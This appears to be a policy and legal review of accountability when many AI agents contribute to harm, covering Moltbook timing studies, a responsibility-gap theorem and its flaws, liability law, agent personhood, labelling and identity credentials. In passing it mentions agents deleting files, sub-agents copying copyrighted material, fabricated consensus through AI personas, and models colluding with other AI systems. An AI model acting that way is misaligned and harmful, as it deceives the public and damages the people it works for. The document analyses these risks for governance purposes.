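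The public could not tell whether the agents had produced this material unprompted or on their owners' instructions. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of posts by their timing. An agent that follows its wake-up schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post will make the intervals irregular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores close to 0, and one that posts five times in ten minutes and then not for two days scores well above 1. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8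 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest scored in between.

The main check on this method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the agents posting in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, and explains that regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. Elsewhere, the paper reports a surge of regular agents over the first few days and explains that they returned before human operators because they needed no reconfiguration. Both findings could be right, because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. The timing classes also showed no relation to promotional language or to the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of human influence, but the same result would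 be expected if timing were a poor measure of that influence.

An agent may also post irregularly because it responds to a mention, retries after hitting a usage limit, decides not to post, or stops when its owner's laptop is off (*Autoreflection*, 2026). *Autoreflection* treats near-perfect regularity as good evidence of automation, but irregularity as only weak evidence of a human. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active agents posted irregularly although they appeared to be automated. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, used a different timing rule and flagged only 8.8 per cent of agents as possibly under human control. Estimates for one platform range from 8.8 to 54.8 per cent, depending heavily on the rule.

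Li also traced six topics that had attracted wide attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the first posters. About 85 per cent of all classified agents were not in the autonomous group, so four chosen at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time.

It may be impossible to tell whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own or on its owner's instruction. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer et al., 2026) argues that for any post an agent produces without direction, an owner could have written a private instruction that led to the same post at the same time. The public evidence is identical in both cases, so a better detector would not help. The paper allows a partial exception when an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could write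 an instruction, because it probably acted without one. But the owner might have told it in advance to comment on that kind of news, so even a fast response proves little about who chose the topic.

Their argument still allows conclusions about large numbers of agents. The researchers also examined whether mentions of tools and techniques spread from one Moltbook community to another. They randomly reordered the times of the mentions in 1,000 trials, keeping the record of which agent posted where, and compared the results with the real sequence. Mentions of harmless tools, and of tools with both good and bad uses, clustered in time more than chance would explain, but mentions of risky techniques did not. The agents may have copied one another, but the clustering could also have arisen because owners gave their agents similar instructions in the same week. The researchers say they cannot fully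 separate these explanations without intervening.

Evidence of a single operator can be stronger. Li found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in one part of the data, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Separate programs that reply to every new post would also comment within seconds of each other. The comments were also more varied than usual, which Li acknowledges could point to several operators. But separate programs would be unlikely to post almost all their comments on the same day.

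Agents can also change their behaviour at the same time without copying one another or sharing an operator. Agents on Moltbook are instructed at setup to fetch a checklist from the platform every half hour and follow it. *Form Without Function* used 41 archived copies of the site to date six changes to the platform's instructions. After a redesign of the checklist in March, daily posts halved. The redesign is a likelier cause than coordination among thousands of owners, which someone who saw only the posts might have suspected. In this case, it is more useful to attribute the change to the platform than to the agents or their operators, and the archived copies made that possible.

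Dividing posts into autonomous and human-directed also leaves out the influence owners have without giving an order. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter posts. In topics, values, emotion and style, agents resembled their own owners more than randomly chosen users. This was true even of agents whose owners hadn't written a public description for them, so the resemblance probably came partly from everyday use, in which an agent picks up its owner's files, requests and interests. An owner may therefore have shaped a post without knowing the agent would write it.

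In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset of 181,585 agents and found that regularly active agents became more repetitive over the weeks and slightly more like one another. They also questioned owners. Those whose agents stayed most varied said that they supplied unusual material and changed it when the posts became dull. Frequent intervention alone did not distinguish them from other owners, so counting an owner's instructions would be a poor measure of influence. Interviews can reveal steering that public posts cannot, but only 11 owners completed them and 53 answered a survey, and someone using agents for spam would have had little reason to volunteer.

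## Who answers when many agents contributed

Even after investigators trace a harm to a dozen people and programs, someone has to decide who answers for it. That may mean accepting blame, explaining what happened, paying compensation or preventing a recurrence. One person may owe some of these and not others. For example, a shop owner whose employee drops a crate on a customer may have to pay even if she did nothing wrong.

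### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum found the same problem in computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The overdoses followed a series of failures by different people, each of whom could point to someone else who should have caught the fault.

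The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a different problem, a responsibility gap, in which no one meets the usual conditions for being held responsible for a harm. People normally answer for what they could control and foresee, but the maker or operator of such a machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) quote him in *Operational Agency*.

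Systems of several agents can combine the two problems. Mukherjee and Chang imagine that a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and that the agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, because it is not a legal person. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not know about the copying. American courts can hold people liable for someone else's infringement, but usually only if they knew of it or had the right and ability to supervise it. The developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses.

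Some philosophers doubt that such gaps matter much. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) attributes to Peter Königs the view that existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. This view is most convincing for compensation. Insurers pay for storm damage without finding a culprit, and they could pay for some damage by agents too. The view is less convincing when victims want an explanation or an assurance that somebody will fix the system, because an insurance payment provides neither.

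There may also be fewer gaps than Matthias's argument suggests. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that the law treats a harm as foreseeable if people could foresee that kind of harm, even if not exactly how it would happen. A company that knows coding agents sometimes delete files can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which file its agent would delete. Each year, published incidents make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know about such risks. The argument is weaker for a private user who has never heard of these incidents.

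Another way to assign responsibility when many agents contributed is to hold responsible the last party that could have refused. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible for doing so, however bad the output was. Burgess holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent, and gives the end user final responsibility for using the service at all. This rule gives a clear answer when a firm's agent follows bad advice from a language model. It works badly when the last party had little chance to refuse, like a reviewer with 4.8 seconds for each action. On a forum full of fake accounts, it would put much of the responsibility on the readers those accounts deceived.

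### A theorem about unassignable blame

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias. They claim to prove that in some groups of humans and AI agents no division of responsibility can be legitimate, however carefully people design the rules. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and require the shares to satisfy four conditions, which they call axioms:

- Attributability: a party can bear a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
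- Foreseeability: a party's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party bears a share above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which humans and agents react to one another. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic program. Each program gets an autonomy score, the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

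Let Λ be the lowest autonomy score of any AI agent in the loop. The central lemma holds that, for certain outcomes that only the loop can produce, nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability axiom, nobody can then bear a share larger than 1 − Λ. If the loop has n parties, their shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so a legitimate division needs

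n(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, which is the same as Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three parties, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If Λ is 0.8, each party may bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility and the three together at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 unassigned. Under the theorem, AI agents can also bear responsibility, so if two of the three parties are AI agents, the one human can bear at most 0.2.

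Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example has a Λ of 0.175, well below the threshold. Their invented group of traders and trading agents is close to it at 0.62, and a tenth of the group's responsibility would be unassigned if Λ rose to 0.70. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random groups, all of which behaved as the theorem predicted, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency.

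The axioms conflict even when one person acts alone, without any AI. Suppose a man burns leaves in his garden, knowing there is a 10 per cent chance that the fire will spread to his neighbour's shed, and it does. He can bear at most a tenth of the responsibility under the foreseeability axiom, and nobody else can bear any under the attributability axiom because nobody else was involved. At least nine-tenths of the responsibility therefore cannot be assigned to anyone.

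This is also a counterexample to the paper's claim that a legitimate division always exists when there is no loop. The proof that one exists below the threshold assumes that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1, but the man's foresight adds up to only 0.1.

The foreseeability axiom is wrong to cap a person's share of the blame for a harm at the chance of that harm. The 10 per cent chance helps determine whether lighting the fire was careless, but once a court decides that it was, the person who lit it owes the neighbour the full value of the shed. Tibebu and Shemtaga base the axiom partly on the idea that liability should match the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm, which here is 100 per cent.

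The lemma also leaves out how often the outcome ordinarily occurs. Because each party has limited information about what the agents will do, the lemma limits the probability that each can give the outcome. But a person can predict a common event without that information. Suppose the trading loop produces at least one badly priced order on 95 per cent of days. A trader who knows nothing about the agents' reasoning can still expect one tomorrow with 95 per cent confidence, although with a Λ of 0.8 the lemma limits her to 20 per cent. An inequality in the paper's appendix does include the outcome's ordinary frequency, which it adds to the term for information.

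Putting it back does not remove every gap. If the bad order appears on only 5 per cent of days and nobody has further information, three parties could each bear 0.05 of the responsibility, leaving 0.85 unassigned. This gap comes from the rarity of the event, as it did with the shed, and not from the agents' autonomy.

The formula also behaves oddly as the number of parties grows. The table shows what it implies when Λ is 0.8.

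| Parties in the loop | Threshold for Λ | Most that all parties can bear | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0 |

Adding parties closes the gap, whereas Thompson's problem of many hands gets worse as more people contribute. A loop of ten can pass by giving each party a tenth of the blame, provided a tenth exceeds the minimum share. That may not amount to accountability, because it can be hard to get an answer when ten parties share the blame.

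The theorem therefore shows a conflict between two attractive ideas, that nobody can bear more blame than they could foresee and that all of the blame must be assigned. When a harm was improbable, the first idea leaves some of the blame unassigned. The theorem does not establish a level of autonomy above which responsibility disappears. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that the impossibility goes away if only the group as a whole has to have caused the outcome. That change is not enough by itself, because the foreseeability axiom would still cap each party's share, a limit that lawyers have generally dropped.

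### Joint, vicarious and strict liability

Under joint and several liability, each party liable for the same harm owes the victim the full amount. Suppose three operators' agents together cause a loss of $90,000, and one operator is bankrupt. If each owed only a third, the victim would recover $60,000. Under joint and several liability, she can claim all $90,000 from either solvent operator, and the operators then settle between themselves who pays what. The victim does not have to work out each operator's share, which helps when records are poor. But the cost falls on whichever party is easiest to find and able to pay, even if its part was small.

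Holding a party liable usually requires a causal link between its conduct and the harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed this in a legal statement of 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement is not binding, but courts are likely to consider it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply the rule of "material contribution to damage" to AI. Under this rule, a claimant does not have to show that the harm would have been avoided without one particular party's breach of duty. It may be enough that several parties each breached a duty and contributed materially to a single harm.

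*New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the taskforce's example. Two waste plants, one with human staff and the other using an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. As summarised there, the example does not quite need the rule. If neither discharge was enough by itself, stopping either one would have prevented the harm, so both plants pass the ordinary but-for test. The rule becomes useful when there are three plants and any two would have been enough, as with the three agents and the bus lane.

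Sometimes only one party caused the harm and nobody can tell which. English courts have an exception for this too, from a 2002 case in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos. A court can hold a party liable for materially increasing the risk when science cannot establish whose conduct did the damage. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) treats this exception and material contribution as separate routes that may both be open to people harmed by AI. But the exception may not help someone harmed by one of five agents whose operators kept no records, because missing records are not a limit of science.

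Neither rule applies to parties that behaved reasonably. If many sensible actions combined to cause the harm, which Reid and colleagues regard as the hardest case for attribution, there may be no breach of duty.

Vicarious liability does not require the defendant to be at fault, and it makes an employer liable for an employee's negligence at work. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce rejected vicarious liability for an operator's AI agents under English law, because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an agent negligently.

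Some organisations also have duties they cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, though such duties are rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the example of an NHS trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool. The trust cannot avoid paying an injured patient by blaming the developer, although it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. This works well when many parties contributed to the harm, because the patient only needs to know which trust was treating her.

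In the theorem, every party's maximum share shrinks as agents become more autonomous. Under English law, however, the taskforce thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to find its developer liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. But developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee, Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports. If three companies build agents on one model and the agents all make the same mistake, the model developer's liability could depend largely on whether it should have expected that mistake.

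The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage their defective products cause, so claimants do not have to prove fault. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, but an organisation does not fall under the directive just because it runs an agent that someone else built.

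Several of its provisions suit systems of many agents. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and how other products that people can be expected to use with it could foreseeably affect it. A developer would therefore find it hard to defend a shopping agent as safe in isolation if the agent foreseeably misbehaved when dealing with other agents. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a company's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed.

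The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A company must disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can try to rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and developers of unpredictable agents may well try this defence.

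Strict product liability in Britain probably does not currently cover pure software, according to Whittaker in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Someone harmed by a faulty agent could therefore have to prove negligence in Manchester but not in Dublin.

Blycha and colleagues say it is unsettled whether strict liability should also fall on whoever deploys an agent or directs a swarm of them. This would make one identifiable party answer for everything the swarm did, avoiding arguments over which agent went wrong. But Blycha and colleagues warn that companies would then avoid using agents, because the companies could not manage or insure against that much liability. Their own proposal is to register agents and tie each one to a legal person, which gives them an interest in finding the existing tools inadequate. Still, insurers do need some way to tell a cautious operator from a reckless one.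 Regulators can also act against developers directly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

Singapore has relied on guidance. When the government launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026, it said humans are "ultimately accountable", according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5, published as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), has sections on multi-agent risks and on dividing responsibilities inside and outside an organisation. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. It can prevent some gaps by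 getting companies to agree in advance who monitors what. However, it gives victims no new legal claim, and companies whose agents interact by chance will have no such agreement.

### Treating a group as one party

When many people inside a company contribute to a harm, lawyers have long sued the company. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that this is more than a convenience, because an organised group can itself be an agent fit to be held responsible, over and above its members. A group qualifies if it faces a significant choice, can form judgements about its options and has control over which it takes.

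Groups can also reach decisions that most of their members reject. Suppose a three-person board will release a trading agent only if the agent is both safe and legal. Ann thinks it is safe but illegal, Ben thinks it is legal but unsafe, and Cara thinks it is safe and legal. If the board votes on each question separately, it will release the agent, because two members consider it safe and two consider it legal, although Ann and Ben would each have held it back. If the agent causes a crash, blaming Ann or Ben for wanting the release would be unfair, and blaming Cara alone would ignore the role of the board's procedure. Holding the board or the company responsible gives it a reason to change how it decides.

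This solves the problem when all the agents belong to one principal. A company with 200 agents is already a legal person, and so is the business behind fifty invented residents. It does not help much when the agents belong to different principals. Three travel assistants from three companies may recommend the same hotel because they share a model, but they have no common procedure for making a decision. A court could declare them a single party, but that party would have no assets to pay a judgment and nobody who could change the assistants' joint behaviour.

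Agents that meet on one platform are an intermediate case. The thousands of owners on Moltbook did not form a group in List and Pettit's sense. Through its checklist, the platform had the kind of control that List and Pettit require, but only over what the checklist governed.

### Legal personhood for AI agents

Lawmakers could make an AI agent a legal person, as they have done with companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should consider this in some cases. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical reasons, and argues that lawmakers can assign them separately. An agent could face sanctions and make contracts without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

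Their main case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it causes harm, and there is no owner to sue. They compare it to a ship whose owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime courts can arrest the ship itself, hear a claim against it and sell it to pay the victim, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. In the same way, a court might seize an agent's operating funds or order a halt to its software.

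The comparison shows that the idea is workable, but a ship, unlike software, is worth a lot of money and can be in only one port at a time. A court that "arrests" an agent may find only $40 in its account and a copy running in another country. Personhood would therefore need a compulsory fund or insurance behind it. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent in which a master could give an enslaved person, who could not be sued, a fund to trade with. Creditors could then claim against the master up to the value of the fund. This limit made the arrangement predictable for masters, but creditors bore any losses beyond it.

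Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that personhood for AI systems "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave victims "to confront a faceless entity" (Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*). He called instead for independent oversight, clear accountability and remedies for harm. Mukherjee and Chang cite laws in Idaho and Utah that already bar legal personhood for AI.

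Giving AI agents legal status could make it easier for companies to avoid responsibility. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline would have had a better argument if the chatbot had been a legal person. Companies already use subsidiaries to limit their liability, and an agent with its own legal status would be cheaper to set up.

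This objection applies less to Leibo and colleagues' strongest case, an agent without an owner, because there is no human responsibility left to obscure. But they extend the idea to agents whose owners cannot be identified. If an agent became the defendant whenever its operator could not be found, operators would have a good reason to disappear. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making the agent's funds available in addition to any claim against the people behind it, not in place of one. Even then, personhood would do little to solve the problem of many hands, because if three agents could each be sued, a court would still have to determine who contributed what.

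Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to hold humans responsible without making AI agents legal persons. A court would examine how an agent pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat these as evidence of the choices made by the people who built, adapted, deployed and used it. For example, if a pricing agent had no safeguard against copying a competitor's prices, that would count against whoever left it out. The method depends on good records and assumes that someone made a choice worth tracing. It would work well against an operator who told fifty accounts to praise a bus lane, but poorly when an agent's behaviour emerged from months of contact with other people's agents.

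### Harm as diffuse as a shift in opinion

Most of these rules start from an injured person with a measurable loss. The EU directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover a changed vote or an opinion that shifted by a few points. Joint and several liability and material contribution make it easier to claim for damage, but they do not widen what counts as damage.

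Courts have good reason not to hold operators liable whenever opinion shifts, because that rule would also penalize honest persuasion with accurate facts. A town that approves a bus lane after a lively debate has not been harmed just because some of the arguments came from software. Fabricated consensus is wrong because of how the operator produces the shift in opinion.

Defamation is a partial exception because it protects reputation, which consists of other people's opinions. Under English law, a candidate could sue if AI accounts falsely accused them of taking bribes. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce suggests anyone who participated in or authorised a publication may count as its publisher, so several parties could be liable for one post. But voters who believed the story have no claim, and nobody can sue for defamation over fifty accounts that praise a policy without mentioning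 a person.

The RealPage litigation shows that the law can address some harms spread thinly over many people. No renter could easily have shown what her rent would have been without the software, but together the renters obtained large settlements from landlords. This was possible because the harm was financial, so rents could be compared, overcharges estimated and a fund divided. There is no similar way to divide compensation among people who were given a distorted impression of what their neighbours think.

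The federal settlement, which made RealPage change its software, is a more useful model for cases about influencing opinion. Such a rule targets conduct, so the authorities do not have to prove how much each victim lost. Likewise, Reddit banned the Zurich researchers' accounts although nobody had established that any user was worse off. A ban on running false personas could work the same way. A regulator would have to show that one operator controlled the fifty accounts, but not that the accounts changed the vote.

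The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers only harms that were not deliberate, so it would be little help with an operator who deceives people deliberately. The law of fraud, election law and platform rules are likely to matter more in such cases.

A conduct rule also fails when nobody has misbehaved. Suppose residents of a town ask their own assistants about the bus lane, and the assistants all lean in favour because they share a model. Each resident asked an honest question, each company offered an ordinary product, and the developer may not have known about the lean. Looking for someone to blame may be pointless. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the philosopher Daniel Tigard's proposal for corrective responsibility, a forward-looking approach in which the party that can fix the problem answers for it.

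In this town, the developer of the shared model answers, though it may have been blameless for the first vote. Once researchers have measured and reported the lean, the developer can foresee the same effect in the next town. A regulator with the power to order a correction would not need to find a voter who had suffered a loss.

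## Disclosure, identity and detection

A regulator has to find out who runs false personas before it can punish anyone for running them. Rules can require operators to disclose that a persona is artificial, and agents or people can carry credentials that others can check. When operators hide their identity, investigators can look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent.

### What the EU requires operators to disclose

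Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 August 2026. It divides duties between providers, which develop a system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. Providers must design conversational systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems generate.

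A deployer must visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

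The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the law in July. The most notable change, according to the law firm Steptoe, was more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. Article 50 kept its August date, except that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings or negotiates for someone must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when the user authorises an action or when it relies on other AI systems' output. A traveller might learn, for example, that her agent's hotel recommendation came from another company's agent. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court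 of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The duty to inform people covers bots on social networks, but not text that a person has properly reviewed and sent. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment before posting it on Reddit, so a similar operation in the EU might escape this duty. Systems that researchers build solely for science are also exempt. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell AI from humans in conversation. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have none of the deployer's duties.

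Likes and shares also largely escape the marking duty. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, argued that people could mistake agents' likes for genuine human opinion. He concluded that the Act probably required providers to mark agents' web requests and browser actions, because an action is an output like any other. The European Commission later took the opposite view of actions that people are not meant to perceive directly, citing web requests and browser actions as examples. But people do see the total number of likes under a post, and the marking duty does little to help a reader looking at 500 likes if 400 of them came from agents.

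American state laws are narrower. California's bot law, as passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It applies only if the operator also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication, and an operator that discloses the bot is not liable. A property developer that uses bots to pose as fifty residents could argue that it had no intent to deceive anyone about content if the bots post only accurate facts about journey times. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professionals to disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations.

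### Whether labels change how people weigh a voice

The argument that labels protect people from undue influence has four premises:

1. Without a label, people take some AI voices for human ones.
2. Labels appear on the voices that would otherwise mislead people.
3. People notice the labels and understand them.
4. People who know that a voice is artificial give it less weight.

The Reddit experiment supports the first premise. The fourth seems to be the premise most often taken for granted in labelling, and the evidence for it is weak. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved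 opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

That experiment tested one message from one author. An argument can be just as good whoever makes it, so readers had no strong reason to discount it. The value of agreement as evidence, however, depends on who agrees and how they came to do so. A label might matter more on fifty posts that repeat one opinion than on a single well-argued post. The laboratory evidence suggests that people would only partly discount agreement from AI, since they were only a little less willing to adopt wording they attributed to AI, and openly artificial agents still made them feel pressure to agree. None of these experiments showed the same crowd to some people with labels and to others without them.

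Labelling AI accounts can also make unlabelled accounts more credible. Suppose 20 of the 100 accounts on a forum are AI, and a new law requires labels on them, but operators label only ten. Before the law, a reader who knew these numbers would put the chance that any one account was AI at 20 per cent. Afterwards, ten of the 90 unlabelled accounts are AI, or about 11 per cent. The reader now has good reason to trust unlabelled accounts more, which benefits the operators who broke the law.

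People may also stop noticing labels, which the European Commission calls "banner blindness". It says that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, with reminders in riskier settings. Chan adds that if most online content becomes AI-generated, knowing that a post is artificial won't help people much in deciding whether to trust it.

A label that names the principal would be more useful than one that only reveals the use of AI. If all fifty posts in favour of the bus lane carried the line "AI agent acting for Hartwell Homes", readers could see that they had one source. But an operator who invents fifty residents to deceive readers is the least likely to add that line. Against such operators, a labelling rule mainly helps with enforcement, because omitting the label is itself a breach.

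### Bans on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The July amendments kept this ban and added others on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

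Fabricated consensus fits the description of a deceptive technique, and the ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals. The other conditions are harder to meet. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. When many voices contributed to a vote, it is hard to show that the technique changed the decision. A swarm that persuades pensioners to buy worthless shares could well meet all the conditions, because each victim can point to a purchase and a loss. Fifty false residents who win approval for a bus lane probably would not, because a bus lane is unlikely to count as significant harm.

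Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, developers should assess the risk of manipulation before anyone is harmed. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says its safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. Those providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

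The code defines this risk as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, especially when people cannot reasonably detect the influence. It also lists a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems as a possible source of risk.

This rule covers developers whose models are shared by many operators, a group the other rules mostly miss. It is less useful when operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they can remove its safeguards. A test of how well one copy persuades one person is also a poor guide to the effect of fifty copies that agree with one another. If a popular model unintentionally favoured bus lanes, that would probably fall outside the definition, because the bias is not strategic.

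### Identifiers that tie an agent to someone

Chan's proposal for marking actions could also identify agents. A web request is structured text, so an AI provider can add a label stating that an AI made the request. Anyone could add such a label, so the provider also signs it with a private key, a number that only the provider holds. The website checks the signature against the provider's public key to confirm who made the label and whether anyone has altered it. The label can identify the provider and include a pseudonymous tag for the user. If a forum catches an agent breaking its rules, it can report the tag to the provider, which can cut off the user without the forum learning the user's name.

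Tags would also let a forum count users instead of accounts. With reliable tags, Moltbook could have published from the start how few people were behind its agents, which outsiders learned only from security researchers. But the reliability of tags depends on how well providers check who their users are. A provider that asks only for an email address could issue fifty tags to the same person. An operator with accounts at five providers would also have five tags.

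Providers have to agree on a common format so that websites know what to look for. NIST, the US standards agency, has made agent security and identity part of its AI Agent Standards Initiative. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store attestations of who an agent is and what it may do. Chan leaves open who should vouch for the keys behind the signatures. That party would have considerable power, because an agent without its approval might be unable to deal with most websites.

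Anyone who controls the software that sends a request can delete the label, and the request will still work. Chan suggests that recipients could refuse requests without one, much as browsers came to expect secure connections once certificates became easy to get. This is realistic where the recipient needs to know whom it is dealing with. For example, a bank can turn away an agent that does not identify its principal. A public forum has a harder problem, because it wants human visitors and cannot tell them apart from agents without labels.

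### Proving that one is a person

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for users to prove they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, checks that an applicant is a person and has not applied before, then issues one credential. The check can rely on something AI cannot yet fake well, such as turning up in person. The holder's phone keeps a secret linked to the credential. When the holder joins a forum, the phone proves mathematically that it has a valid credential and generates a pseudonym that works only on that forum. A second attempt to join produces the same pseudonym, so the forum can limit each person to one account. Another website receives a different pseudonym, and the two sites cannot link them even if they compare records.

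The credential limits how many accounts a person can have but does not show who wrote the posts. Someone with a credential could let an agent post all day, and the account would still count as one person. This is the right test for fabricated consensus, because an operator who wanted to pose as fifty residents would need fifty credentials.

The operator could rent credentials from the people who hold them. At an invented price of $20 a month each, enough credentials to pose as fifty residents would cost $1,000 a month. That is a serious expense for someone used to buying comments in bulk, but not for a property company. The privacy protection makes renting more attractive, because the same credential gives its renter a different pseudonym on every site. An operator who wanted three agreeing voices on each of a thousand forums would need only three credentials, and nobody comparing the forums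 could see that the accounts all used the same three. Issuers can make renting harder by requiring holders to reconfirm their identity periodically. Schroeder and colleagues recommend such checks, mainly to stop people from hijacking verified accounts, and suggest small subscription fees to deter operators of many bots.

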